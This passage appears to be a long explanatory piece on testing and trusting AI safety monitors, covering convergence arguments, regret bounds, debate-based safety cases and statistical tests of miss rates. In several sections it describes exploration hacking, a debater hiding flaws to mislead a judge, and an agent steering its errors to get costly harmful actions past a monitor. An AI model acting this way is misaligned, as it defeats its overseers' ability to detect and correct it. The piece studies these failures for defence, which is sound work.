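Here $d\Psi$ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is, $N_H$ is the number of such patterns, and $K^{\mu}$ and $K$ measure how much the initial settings and the training favour dangerous Predictors. The appendix gives $d\Psi$ for an idealised case in which errors point in all directions equally often. Suppose a Predictor can err in 10,000 independent directions and harm depends on 100 of them. On average, these account for 1% of its squared error, and the Predictor is dangerous if they account for at least 5%. Then $d\Psi$ is about 206, and a single pattern has a share of at most about $10^{-90}$.

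That margin can disappear quickly. According to the paper, both $K$ and $\ln N_H$ should be of the same order as the number of harm-related directions, which is 100 in this example. If both are exactly 100 and $K^{\mu}$ is zero, the bound rises from $10^{-90}$ to 0.16%. If both are 104, it exceeds 100%. Another problem, described in the appendix, is "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can change a great deal with little effect on its loss. If the harm-related directions are so flat that they already make up 5% of a typical Predictor's error, $d\Psi$ falls to zero.

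Nobody can compute $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly. The paper proposes that investigators train many Predictors and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Such a search could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small if it turned up many, but it could not establish the claim. If investigators drew 1,000 Predictors at random from a band and none was dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the dangerous share is below 0.3%, a bound three billion times the one in a trillion assumed above. The paper suggests that readers who reject Requirement 5.23 fall back on the limit result, but that result gives no step by which the Predictor is safe.

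### The posterior is not the truth

The theorem covers only harm that requires coordinated errors, not ordinary mistakes from too little data or computation, which may account for most of a working monitor's misses. It also measures danger by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm under the true theory, whereas even a perfectly converged Predictor is only as accurate as the posterior it matches.

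For the clean-up script, the average of the five theories' risk estimates, weighted by their exact posterior probabilities, is 1.76%. With unlimited computation the Predictor would return that figure, and the paper's definition of danger would use it too. But if theory E is true, the risk is 40%. More training cannot close this gap, because the data and the prior already fix the posterior. To protect the backups, the operator needs either new observations that favour E or a rule that gives E more influence than its 1% posterior probability.

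## Deciding now with a monitor that may not have converged

An operator often has to decide before she knows whether her monitor has converged. She can still assign a probability to the possibility that it hasn't, and account for it in each decision.

Suppose the monitor in the running example misses 1% of harmful actions if it has settled. The operator thinks there is a 10% chance that it has not, in which case it misses half of them. Its false alarm rate is 1% either way. (The 10% is her bridging premise.) The average miss rate is then

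$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%.$$

### What the doubt costs

Clearing an action is worthwhile on average if the benefit exceeds the possible harm multiplied by the probability that the action is harmful. The last column of this table gives the harm at which the benefit equals that product.

| Monitor | Misses per day | Risk in a cleared action | Break-even harm, as a multiple of the benefit |
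|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Settled | 1 | 1.01 in a million | 990,000 |
| Not settled | 50 | 50.5 in a million | 19,800 |
| 10% chance of not having settled | 5.9 on average | 5.96 in a million | 168,000 |

Suppose a clean-up job would save one dollar in storage but might destroy data worth 500,000 dollars, and is as likely to be harmful as any other action. If the monitor has settled and clears the job, the expected loss is about 51 cents, which is less than the saving, so the operator should let it run. But when she accounts for the chance that the monitor has not settled, the expected loss is 2.98 dollars, so she should not run the job.

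She doesn't have to defend the exact figure of 10%, because the break-even point for this job is a 2% chance that the monitor has not settled, or 1% if an unsettled monitor would miss everything. For many other actions the doubt makes no difference. A "safe" verdict is good enough even from a monitor that has certainly not settled if the possible harm is less than 19,800 times the benefit, and above 990,000 times the benefit it is not good enough even from a settled one.

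### Misses that come together

The average of 5.9 misses a day is misleading because the operator will see about one miss a day if the monitor has converged and about fifty if it has not.

A monitor known to miss 5.9% of harmful actions, with each miss independent of the others, would miss about 590 of the 10,000 harmful actions the agent performs in a hundred days, and almost certainly between 500 and 700. The operator's own monitor, if its miss rate stays the same over that period, has a 90% chance of missing about 100 and a 10% chance of missing about 5,000. Both monitors miss 590 on average, but a company that could survive 1,000 misses and not 5,000 can safely use the first, while the second has a 10% chance of ruining it.

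Making more decisions does not average out the doubt about whether the monitor has converged, because every decision depends on that same fact. Spreading the work over a thousand agents does not help either if they all use copies of that monitor.

The operator's doubt shrinks only when she learns something about the monitor. If missed harm comes to light the same day, she can tell by evening whether the monitor missed one harmful action or fifty, and a monitor that hasn't converged will have let through about fifty. If it comes to light after a year, she may have cleared more than 18,000. The total harm therefore depends on the damage from each miss and on how quickly she can correct the monitor.

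### When eventual accuracy is enough

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, uses these two quantities to define a setting in which a system only needs to become accurate eventually. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may do badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. Such a system can be a monitor that decides which actions to clear.

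Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is a total shortfall, compared with a system that decides as its developers intend, of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Christiano measures the shortfall from a decision by supposing that every later decision is as intended. Suppose all decisions in a run are as intended, and we replace them in order, one at a time, with the system's actual decisions. Each replacement adds the shortfall from that decision, and the total is what online learning theorists call "regret". For convex losses, where the error plotted against the system's settings forms a single bowl, standard training methods keep regret over $T$ decisions to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano argues that a similar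 bound is reasonable to expect for them, but does not prove one.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most one dollar, retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, and the constant hidden in "of order" is 1.

| Decisions | Largest total shortfall (dollars) | Per decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 million (one day) | 100,000 | 10 cents |
| 100 million (100 days) | 1 million | 1 cent |
| 10 billion (27 years) | 10 million | 0.1 cent |

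The total shortfall keeps growing, but the average shortfall falls towards zero. If a good decision is worth five cents on average, the shortfall could cancel the whole benefit for the first four days and a fifth of it after a hundred days. The operator does not need to know which day the monitor settles.

The bound depends heavily on the delay, though. At a million decisions a day, a delay of 100 decisions lasts about nine seconds. If she retrains once a day, $k$ is a million, and after a hundred days the formula allows a shortfall of ten billion dollars, although she can lose at most a hundred million dollars on a hundred million decisions at one dollar each. For convex losses, rotating among $k$ separate learners gives a better bound, because each learner has its feedback before its next turn. That bound is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, which is ten million dollars here, or ten cents per decision.

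The calculation also relies on correct feedback. Christiano warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still get worse through many small steps that nobody understands.

The argument fails if a single action can cause a large, irreversible loss. Suppose one of the agent's possible actions would delete the only copy of data worth ten million dollars. Then $\rho$ is ten million dollars, and even with retraining every 100 decisions, the bound after a hundred days is ten trillion. The bound is still valid, but it is too large to rule out anything the operator fears. Retraining can't prevent the deletion, because the monitor would learn from it only after the data was gone. *Online Learning 3* identifies this as a general problem for standard online learning, where regret often grows with the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes.

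### What the UK's AI Security Institute means by an asymptotic guarantee

The low-stakes condition is central to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment work. In its May 2025 research agenda, the institute defines asymptotic guarantees as proofs that a process with "enough resources", such as training time, network capacity and good human data, will meet some specification. These are limit guarantees in a broad sense. The institute favours them because it thinks tests on current models may be too weak and complete formal verification too hard.

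*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies this approach to the AI research agent that its developer trains to be honest through debates. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with another policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
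3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat larger share $\varepsilon$ during use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 corresponds to the claim that a monitor has converged. The sketch's proposed evidence for it includes diminishing returns from further training, but improvement can also stop because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn high rewards so that training does not reinforce them. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a debater that could expose a flaw in an argument but does not, which leads the judge to a false conclusion. The debater's reward then levels off just as it would at a real equilibrium. This can happen even if every policy with the highest possible reward is safe, because training never finds those policies.

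One proposed test is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly. Part of the operator's 10% doubt may therefore concern a monitor that will never converge, and more training would not reduce that part.

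Claim 2 allows a permanent share of errors, and this changes the regret calculation. The sketch gives the total shortfall as being of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

With the earlier figures and an $\varepsilon'$ of 1%, each term comes to a million dollars after a hundred days. After 27 years, the first term is ten million dollars and the second is a hundred million. More training therefore never brings the average loss per decision below one cent. That loss is acceptable if a good decision is worth five cents, but not if one error can destroy a company.

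The sketch supports claim 4 by limiting what the agent can do. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. A checker model debates the paper several times, and the developer uses it only if it passes every time. Sabotage should then require several bad actions in the same run. Claim 4 is false by definition in settings where one bad action is enough. Claim 3 also fails there, because online training can correct only errors that the developer can tolerate.

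Work on these problems continues. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 projects with a total of £27 million. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, has since cofounded the research organisation Resolution. According to the summary of his June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, nobody has a strong argument that AI companies' current safety plans will work.

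### When the system can choose where the errors fall

An error rate is less reassuring if the errors are not random. Learning theory usually treats errors as occurring in a random share of cases, but UK AISI's agenda points out that the worst case for safety is a system capable enough to control where they occur.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in 1,000 is a mistake on average, and sabotage takes at least five bad actions in the same run. If the mistakes are random and independent, about four runs in 1,000 contain five or more. But 1,000 runs contain about 1,000 mistakes in total, so a system that could choose when to make them could sabotage about 200 runs without changing the average error rate. The sketch treats each error as if it had the worst possible effect, but its calculation also requires the runs to be isolated so that the system cannot coordinate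 between them.

The same problem affects the settled monitor in the running example, which misses one of a hundred harmful actions a day. Suppose 99 of those actions would cost 100 dollars each and one would cost a million. If every action has a 1% chance of getting through, the expected loss is about 10,100 dollars a day. If the agent has learned what the monitor fails to recognise and uses this to get the costliest action through, the miss rate is still 1% but the loss is a million dollars a day.

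Agents may not be this strategic, and the sketch suggests that the mistakes human judges miss may tend to be less severe. An operator who relies on that tendency needs evidence for it, because neither the error rate nor the proof of convergence implies it.

UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect by itself. This helps against occasional mistakes, but not if the outputs share the same fault, as outputs from copies of one monitor would. A system can also do damage without making any error a judge would recognise. For example, if a programming task has thousands of correct solutions, a misaligned system could pick one that makes a later attack easier.

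### Convergence by way of the disaster

The only danger considered so far is that harm comes before the monitor converges, but for some learning systems, harm is part of how they converge. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that learn to earn rewards in an unknown environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position.

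The last condition makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. The guarantee still holds if the agent falls into a trap where no agent could earn anything, because doing nothing useful is optimal there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability one, be destroyed or lose all recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer do this would have lost much of its ability to act. The proof assumes that no course of action yields almost the maximum reward forever, and it has two steps:

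1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it tried some risky plan only ten times. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has observed but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. An agent that never tries again would not be optimal in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
2. If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, enough tries make destruction practically certain. With a chance of 1%, for example, 459 independent tries bring the total above 99%.

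A monitor could have the same problem if it learned only from the results of actions it cleared. If it wrongly predicted that deleting old backups was harmful, it would be guaranteed to correct that error only if it kept clearing deletions. An operator should therefore ask how a monitor gets its data before relying on a proof that it converges.

An agent that weighs costs and benefits behaves differently. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns half a point, while a second action earns nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and a full point after that. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of only 1/103 that the second action will ever earn anything, too low to justify giving up half a point to try again. If the second action would have started earning points at step 200, the agent never finds out. Stopping is still the right decision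 given its evidence, even though it gives up the limit guarantee.

We can't reasonably expect certainty that an agent is safe at every moment. If an agent learns human values from observations, some sequence of observations would convince it that people would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could in principle flip exactly the bits in its memory that produce this sequence. The probability is tiny but not zero, so nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability one. It may still be safe in the limit, since it can learn how often bits flip and allow for that.

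An operator can ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of corrupted memory. A high-probability bound for a finite time would be enough for her, and unlike safety in the limit, it would give her information about the near future.

### Leaving the dangerous lessons to someone else

Kosoy has developed a bound of this more useful kind for an agent that can delegate to an adviser. At each step, the agent acts only if it is confident enough that the adviser could have chosen the same action, which it can infer from similar cases. Otherwise it lets the adviser act. The agent's regret is bounded if the adviser never falls into a trap and always has some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The basic result covers environments with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The safety depends mostly on the assumption about the adviser. For an operator,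 that assumption might be that an experienced administrator would never delete the last backup.

Cohen and colleagues apply a related idea to much more general environments. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its requests for help become rarer over time. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over twenty runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 6.7% of steps. However, its guarantee also holds only in the limit, so Mentee may still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

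Another way to avoid learning from harmful mistakes in use is to simulate them during training. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. During training, a judge can label any imagined sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic. In use, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. With unlimited computation, a developer could search every possible environment before each real episode, add any catastrophe found to the training data as a bad example, and repeat until the search found none.

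That search is far too large to carry out, so Christiano proposes replacing it with an adversary, a second system that tries to provoke a catastrophe. The agent starts a real episode only after the adversary has failed in a set number of games. Much of the convergence then happens in these games, where mistakes do little harm, but a real environment may contain a danger that the adversary did not find.

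A reader's objection shows that even the ideal version needs an assumption about the world. If the environment can do anything and the judge evaluates only outcomes, some environments produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. Either the environment must be limited, or the judge must assess whether the agent made a bad decision. *Online Learning 2* adds that rehearsing separately in a simulation is safe only if the system cannot escape it.

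### Waiting, restricting, asking or acting

The operator still has to decide about the clean-up job that saves $1 and might destroy data worth $500,000. Suppose a reviewer could check the job in thirty seconds for 20 cents and would catch 90% of the harmful jobs that the monitor clears. The operator could instead copy the data first for 10 cents, which would reduce the possible loss to $5,000, the cost of restoring the data. The table gives the expected gain or loss in dollars after the monitor has cleared the job.

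| Choice | Monitor has settled | Monitor has not settled | With 10% doubt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act | +0.49 | −24.25 | −1.98 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the reviewer | +0.75 | −1.73 | +0.50 |
| Copy the data, then act | +0.89 | +0.65 | +0.87 |

Copying is the best choice here whether or not the monitor has converged, so the operator doesn't need to know whether it has. Copying lowers the stakes of the decision by reducing $\rho$. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, and copying helps only with harm that someone can undo.

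Asking a person to review an action makes a harmful mistake less likely but no less damaging. Review works well if the person notices what the monitor misses, and hardly at all if the same disguise fools both. A thousand reviews a day would take one person more than eight hours, and checking all of the agent's million actions would take about a thousand people.

Waiting helps only if the monitor is likely to settle in the meantime. Suppose half of the remaining unsettled monitors settle every thirty days. The operator's doubt that her monitor has settled then falls from 10% to 2% after about seventy days, when acting on its verdict breaks even. After ninety days, acting is worth 19 cents on average. If the monitor has stopped improving for a reason such as exploration hacking, she could wait for years with no benefit. While she waits, she can let the agent take actions that could do only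 a little harm, and use the results to retrain the monitor.

The choice is hardest when restoring a copy can't undo the harm, as when an agent might publish a customer's medical records. With the same benefit, possible loss and doubt, asking the reviewer is better than blocking the action only if the reviewer catches at least 73% of the harmful actions that the monitor clears.

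## Testing a monitor on a finite sample

The operator guessed that there was a 10% chance her monitor had not settled. She can replace that guess with a measurement if she freezes the monitor, so that it stops learning and nobody changes its settings. A frozen monitor has a definite miss rate on a given population of harmful actions, and she can estimate that rate from fresh labelled cases. She can do this even if more training would have improved the monitor or nobody has proved that it converges.

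### Zero misses in 299 cases

Suppose she wants to show that the miss rate is below 1%. If the true rate is $p$ and she draws $n$ harmful cases at random, the monitor catches all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. She picks $n$ so that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would rarely manage this:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

With $p = 1\%$ the smallest such $n$ is 299. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many cases. In the running example, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, she also has to find them:

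| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases without a miss | Actions to label | Days of the agent's work |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 3 million | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million | 30 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 million | 300 |

Many tests are much smaller. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), common advice to developers is to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases. If a monitor misses none of 50 harmful cases, the test rules out only miss rates above 5.8%. With 10 harmful cases, it rules out only those above 26%.

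The test also often rejects good monitors. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.1% fails 26% of the time, because a single miss is enough to fail. If the operator decides in advance to allow one miss, she needs 473 cases to rule out a miss rate of 1%, and the same monitor passes 92% of the time.

A bad monitor has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, but the chance that a monitor that passes is bad can be much higher. Suppose a company tests 100 monitors, of which 95 are bad and miss 1% of harmful actions, while the other five miss none. About five of the bad monitors pass along with the five good ones, so about half of the monitors that pass are bad.

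This calculation assumes that the test cases are representative of the harmful actions the monitor will face, that their labels are correct, and that the operator did not use these cases to choose the monitor or its threshold. It does not rely on a guarantee in the limit.

Labelling errors can make a good monitor fail the test or a bad one pass. If 1% of the cases labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect monitor clears those cases, they count as misses, and the monitor passes only 5% of the time. Failing to label harmful actions as harmful is more dangerous. If the same disguise hides such actions from both the monitor and the investigators, they never enter the test set as harmful, and the monitor can pass while missing all of them.

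Using the test set to choose the monitor is a subtler mistake. Suppose a developer writes twenty versions of a monitor's instructions, tests them all on the same 299 cases and keeps one that misses nothing. If every version misses 1% of harmful actions and they err independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one version misses nothing on the test.

### Finding enough harmful cases

Labelling 3 million actions at thirty seconds each takes 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one reviewer. Labelling only the alarms, about 10,000 a day, would take less time but reveal no misses, because those are among the 989,902 actions that the monitor clears each day. If the operator checks a random 100,000 of the cleared actions and finds nothing harmful, there could still be thirty misses a day alongside 99 catches, a miss rate of 23%.

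She can enrich the sample by using a second monitor to rank the cleared actions. Reviewers can then label the most suspicious 1% and a random hundredth of the rest, counting each miss they find in the rest as a hundred. This estimate is right on average, because every cleared action had a known chance of selection, and it needs about 19,700 labels a day instead of nearly a million. But enrichment is better at finding misses than at ruling them out. If the reviewers find no misses at all in thirty days, the rest could still contain up to ten a day, which allows a miss rate of 9%.

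The cheapest method is to have a team write harmful actions, so that the labels are certain. The bound then covers only actions like the ones the team writes, as with constructed training examples. Suppose the team imitates 90% of the harmful actions that the agent really takes, and the monitor catches all of those and half of the rest. Its true miss rate is 5%, but it passes the test without a miss, however many cases the team writes.

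### Letting the test cases set the threshold

Many monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Conformal methods choose the threshold from a finite set of labelled cases and still give a guarantee about the next case. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal method to a monitor that follows a language model's output step by step. After each step a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold.

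To control misses, one takes the lowest score that each of 299 harmful cases reached and sets the threshold so that it catches all but the two highest. If the next harmful case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 300. The monitor misses it only if it lands in the top three, which has a probability of 3/300, or 1%. In general, a threshold that misses $m$ of $n$ harmful cases gives a miss probability of at most

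$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

This holds even if the cases aren't independent, as long as they and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

But the 1% is an average over all the sets of 299 cases that the operator might have drawn. In about 42% of such sets, the threshold she ends up with has a true miss rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version, which limits the miss rate with a stated confidence. They recommend it where a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough data. With 299 cases, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the threshold must not miss any of the cases, which is the same requirement as the zero-miss rule. That rule remains valid even though the operator is choosing a threshold, because she moves a single number in one direction by a procedure she fixed beforehand. This reasoning does not apply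 to a developer who picks the best of twenty sets of instructions.

The guarantee holds even if the score has nothing to do with harm, but then a threshold that catches 99% of harmful actions also flags 99% of harmless ones. Schirmer and colleagues tested their method on solutions to mathematics problems, where a miss is a wrong solution that the monitor lets through. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, but false alarms were frequent when the limit was strict. Their calibration and test cases came from the same dataset, so the experiment confirms that the procedure works when its assumption is true, but can't show that future cases will resemble the calibration set.

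### Looking after every case

Suppose the monitor misses one of the 299 cases, so the operator extends the test to 473 cases, allowing one miss, and if the monitor fails again, to 628, allowing two. Each test alone would pass a monitor with a 1% miss rate at most 5% of the time, but an operator willing to run all three would pass it 9.3% of the time. If she kept extending the test indefinitely, she would be certain to pass the monitor eventually, because chance would at some point produce a good enough run.

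A sequential test lets her check the results as often as she likes. She starts with one imaginary dollar of capital and bets that the monitor is good. She multiplies the capital by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each catch and by 0.1 after each miss. Each factor is the probability of that result at a miss rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a miss rate of 1%. The monitor passes if the capital ever reaches $20.

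If the true miss rate is 1%, the bet is fair, because the expected factor is

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1.$$

If the miss rate is higher, she loses on average. By Ville's inequality, her capital then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often she checks it.

A monitor that misses nothing passes after 332 harmful cases, 33 more than in the fixed test. Each miss divides the capital by ten, so the monitor needs about 255 more cases to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% is certain to pass eventually, after about 445 cases on average. The fixed test rejects such a monitor about a quarter of the time.

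The bet also does poorly if the true miss rate is 0.5%. The losses then outweigh the gains in the long run, and the monitor has only about an even chance of ever passing, although it meets the 1% limit. The operator can instead put half her dollar on 0.1% and half on 0.5%. Each catch multiplies the half on 0.5% by 0.995/0.99, and each miss multiplies it by 0.5. With this split, a perfect monitor needs 387 cases to pass, and one with a miss rate of 0.5% passes within about 2,400 on average.

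Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes it as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Splitting the dollar works because an average of e-values is also an e-value, even when they depend on one another, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) adds that one can multiply successive e-values as data arrive. P-values, the usual measure in fixed-size tests, generally need corrections when used this way.

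*E-valuator* (2025) uses the same idea within a single run of an agent. It computes how much more probable a verifier's step-by-step scores are in failed runs than in successful ones. For a false alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. The guarantee is exact for the true ratio, but the software has to estimate the ratio from past runs. In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the version with the estimated ratio exceeded its permitted false alarm rate at the 5% and 10% settings for one of two language models. Estimation error is a likely reason. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures, since it tests the hypothesis that the run is going well.

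### A monitor that keeps learning

If the monitor retrains every night, a test that needs three days of harmful actions never finishes on any one version, and results for Monday's version don't automatically carry over to Tuesday's. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem with repairs to ordinary software. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure.

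The operator can test every version if updates are rare. To keep the total chance of ever passing a bad version at 5%, she can allow version $k$, if it is bad, a $5\%/(k(k+1))$ chance of passing, since these chances add up to 5%. The first version then needs 368 cases without a miss, and the tenth needs 766. Each version needs new cases, because the monitor may have trained on the old ones, or developers may have kept the updates that did well on them.

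For frequent updates there is another method, which is to record each verdict before the monitor sees the label and only then use the label for training. Every case is then a fair test of the version that judged it. Suppose that, given everything that happened before, the version facing the $i$th harmful case has a probability $e_i$ of missing it. Surprises above and below these probabilities cancel out on average. A relative of Hoeffding's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

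$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \;\le\; \text{share of misses} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 30 misses in 3,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the average miss probability is at most 3.2%. The cases don't have to be i.i.d., and the monitor may change in any way between them.

But like the anytime bound for a learning monitor, this bound is on an average over past cases. All thirty misses could have come in the last thirty cases, after an update this morning broke the monitor. If the cases are i.i.d., the operator can pick one of the 3,000 versions at random, freeze it and deploy it. Its expected miss rate is the average over all the versions, for which she has a bound. In exchange for that bound, she may be giving up a better current version for an older one.

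The sequential test also supports a weaker conclusion when the monitor learns. If every version had a miss rate of at least 1%, the capital would still have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the operator can conclude that some version had a miss rate below 1%, but not that the current version does.

She can detect deterioration by betting in the other direction. Suppose she bets on a miss rate of 5% against 1%, so that a miss multiplies her capital by 5 and a catch multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. If the miss rate jumps to 5% on the first day, her capital reaches 20 after nearly 90 harmful cases on average. If the jump comes after thirty good days, her capital has shrunk so much that reaching 20 takes nearly nineteen days. An e-detector avoids this delay by opening a new bet at every case and adding up the capital in all of them. If the alarm sounds at a total of 10,000,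 false alarms come at least 10,000 harmful cases, or a hundred days, apart on average, and the e-detector detects the jump within about 150 cases on average. It needs prompt labels for the misses, which are hard to get because nobody has noticed those cases.

These tests are still needed after the monitor's error curve has gone flat. In the earlier example of slow learning, the error never fell below $1/\log_2 n$ after $n$ examples. If it follows that curve exactly, it is 4.03% on day 30 and 3.87% on day 60. Ordinary noise would hide such a small change, so the error would seem to have settled at about 4%, although its limit is zero. The error can also jump after a flat stretch, when the agent starts using a tool that it has not used before. Verdicts that stay the same are no better evidence, since a monitor that has answered "no backdoor" for two hundred days may give this answer about every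 agent.

A flat error curve that is low and based on sound labels is still evidence that the monitor's error was low during the period it covers. The operator can use that evidence without deciding whether the monitor has settled.

### How far testing can go

This problem is decades old in safety-critical engineering. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which requires an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

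An operator who fears a single irreversible miss has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose she wants 95% confidence that the chance of any miss in the coming year is below 10%. If misses occur at a constant rate, she needs to observe more than 28 years without a miss.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian route. They start from a particular kind of ignorance about the failure rate and show that after a period $t_0$ without failure, the probability of surviving a further period $t$ is

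$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After thirty days without a miss, the monitor therefore has an even chance of going another thirty without one. To be 95% confident that it will miss nothing in the next year, the operator would need nineteen years without a miss. She could reach that confidence sooner only with strong prior beliefs, and most of it would then come from those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours has to believe almost from the start that the median time to failure is a million hours in order to believe it after the test.

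Repairing software until it is reliable enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level, about three in a million billion. Even if the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In the test data that Littlewood and Strigini examine, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

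Faster testing helps only up to a point. A monitor can judge recorded actions much faster than an agent produces them, so computing time is rarely the obstacle, but Butler and Finelli note that a tester also has to determine whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their own earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers make very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether we can trust the test equipment and the procedure that decides what counts as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and they reject the fixed numerical limit that others had attributed to them.

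An operator who combines two monitors still has to test the pair, because both may miss the same harmful actions. If their errors were independent, two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions would together miss only 0.01%. But some inputs are harder than others, and Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that this alone makes separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 2% of harmful actions are hard, and each monitor independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each monitor then misses 1% of all harmful actions, and together they miss 0.5%, which is fifty times the rate that independence would imply. Showing that the pair misses less than 0.01% again takes 29,956 test cases.

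### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close each harmful case came to getting through, and some come much closer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to study whether a language model that refused every dangerous request in a small test would comply with one in a much larger set. For each request, the paper measures the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance can be one in a million, so a single answer would almost never reveal it.

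They then looked at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. Results about extreme values suggest that for many distributions, when $n$ is large,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $c$ and $k$. Jones and colleagues fitted these constants to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolated. For example, suppose the worst request in a hundred has a probability of one in a million and the worst in a thousand has one in 10,000. The logarithm shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

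In the main experiment, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about fifty, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the more serious error for safety, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

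To save computation, Jones and colleagues made most of these forecasts about the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

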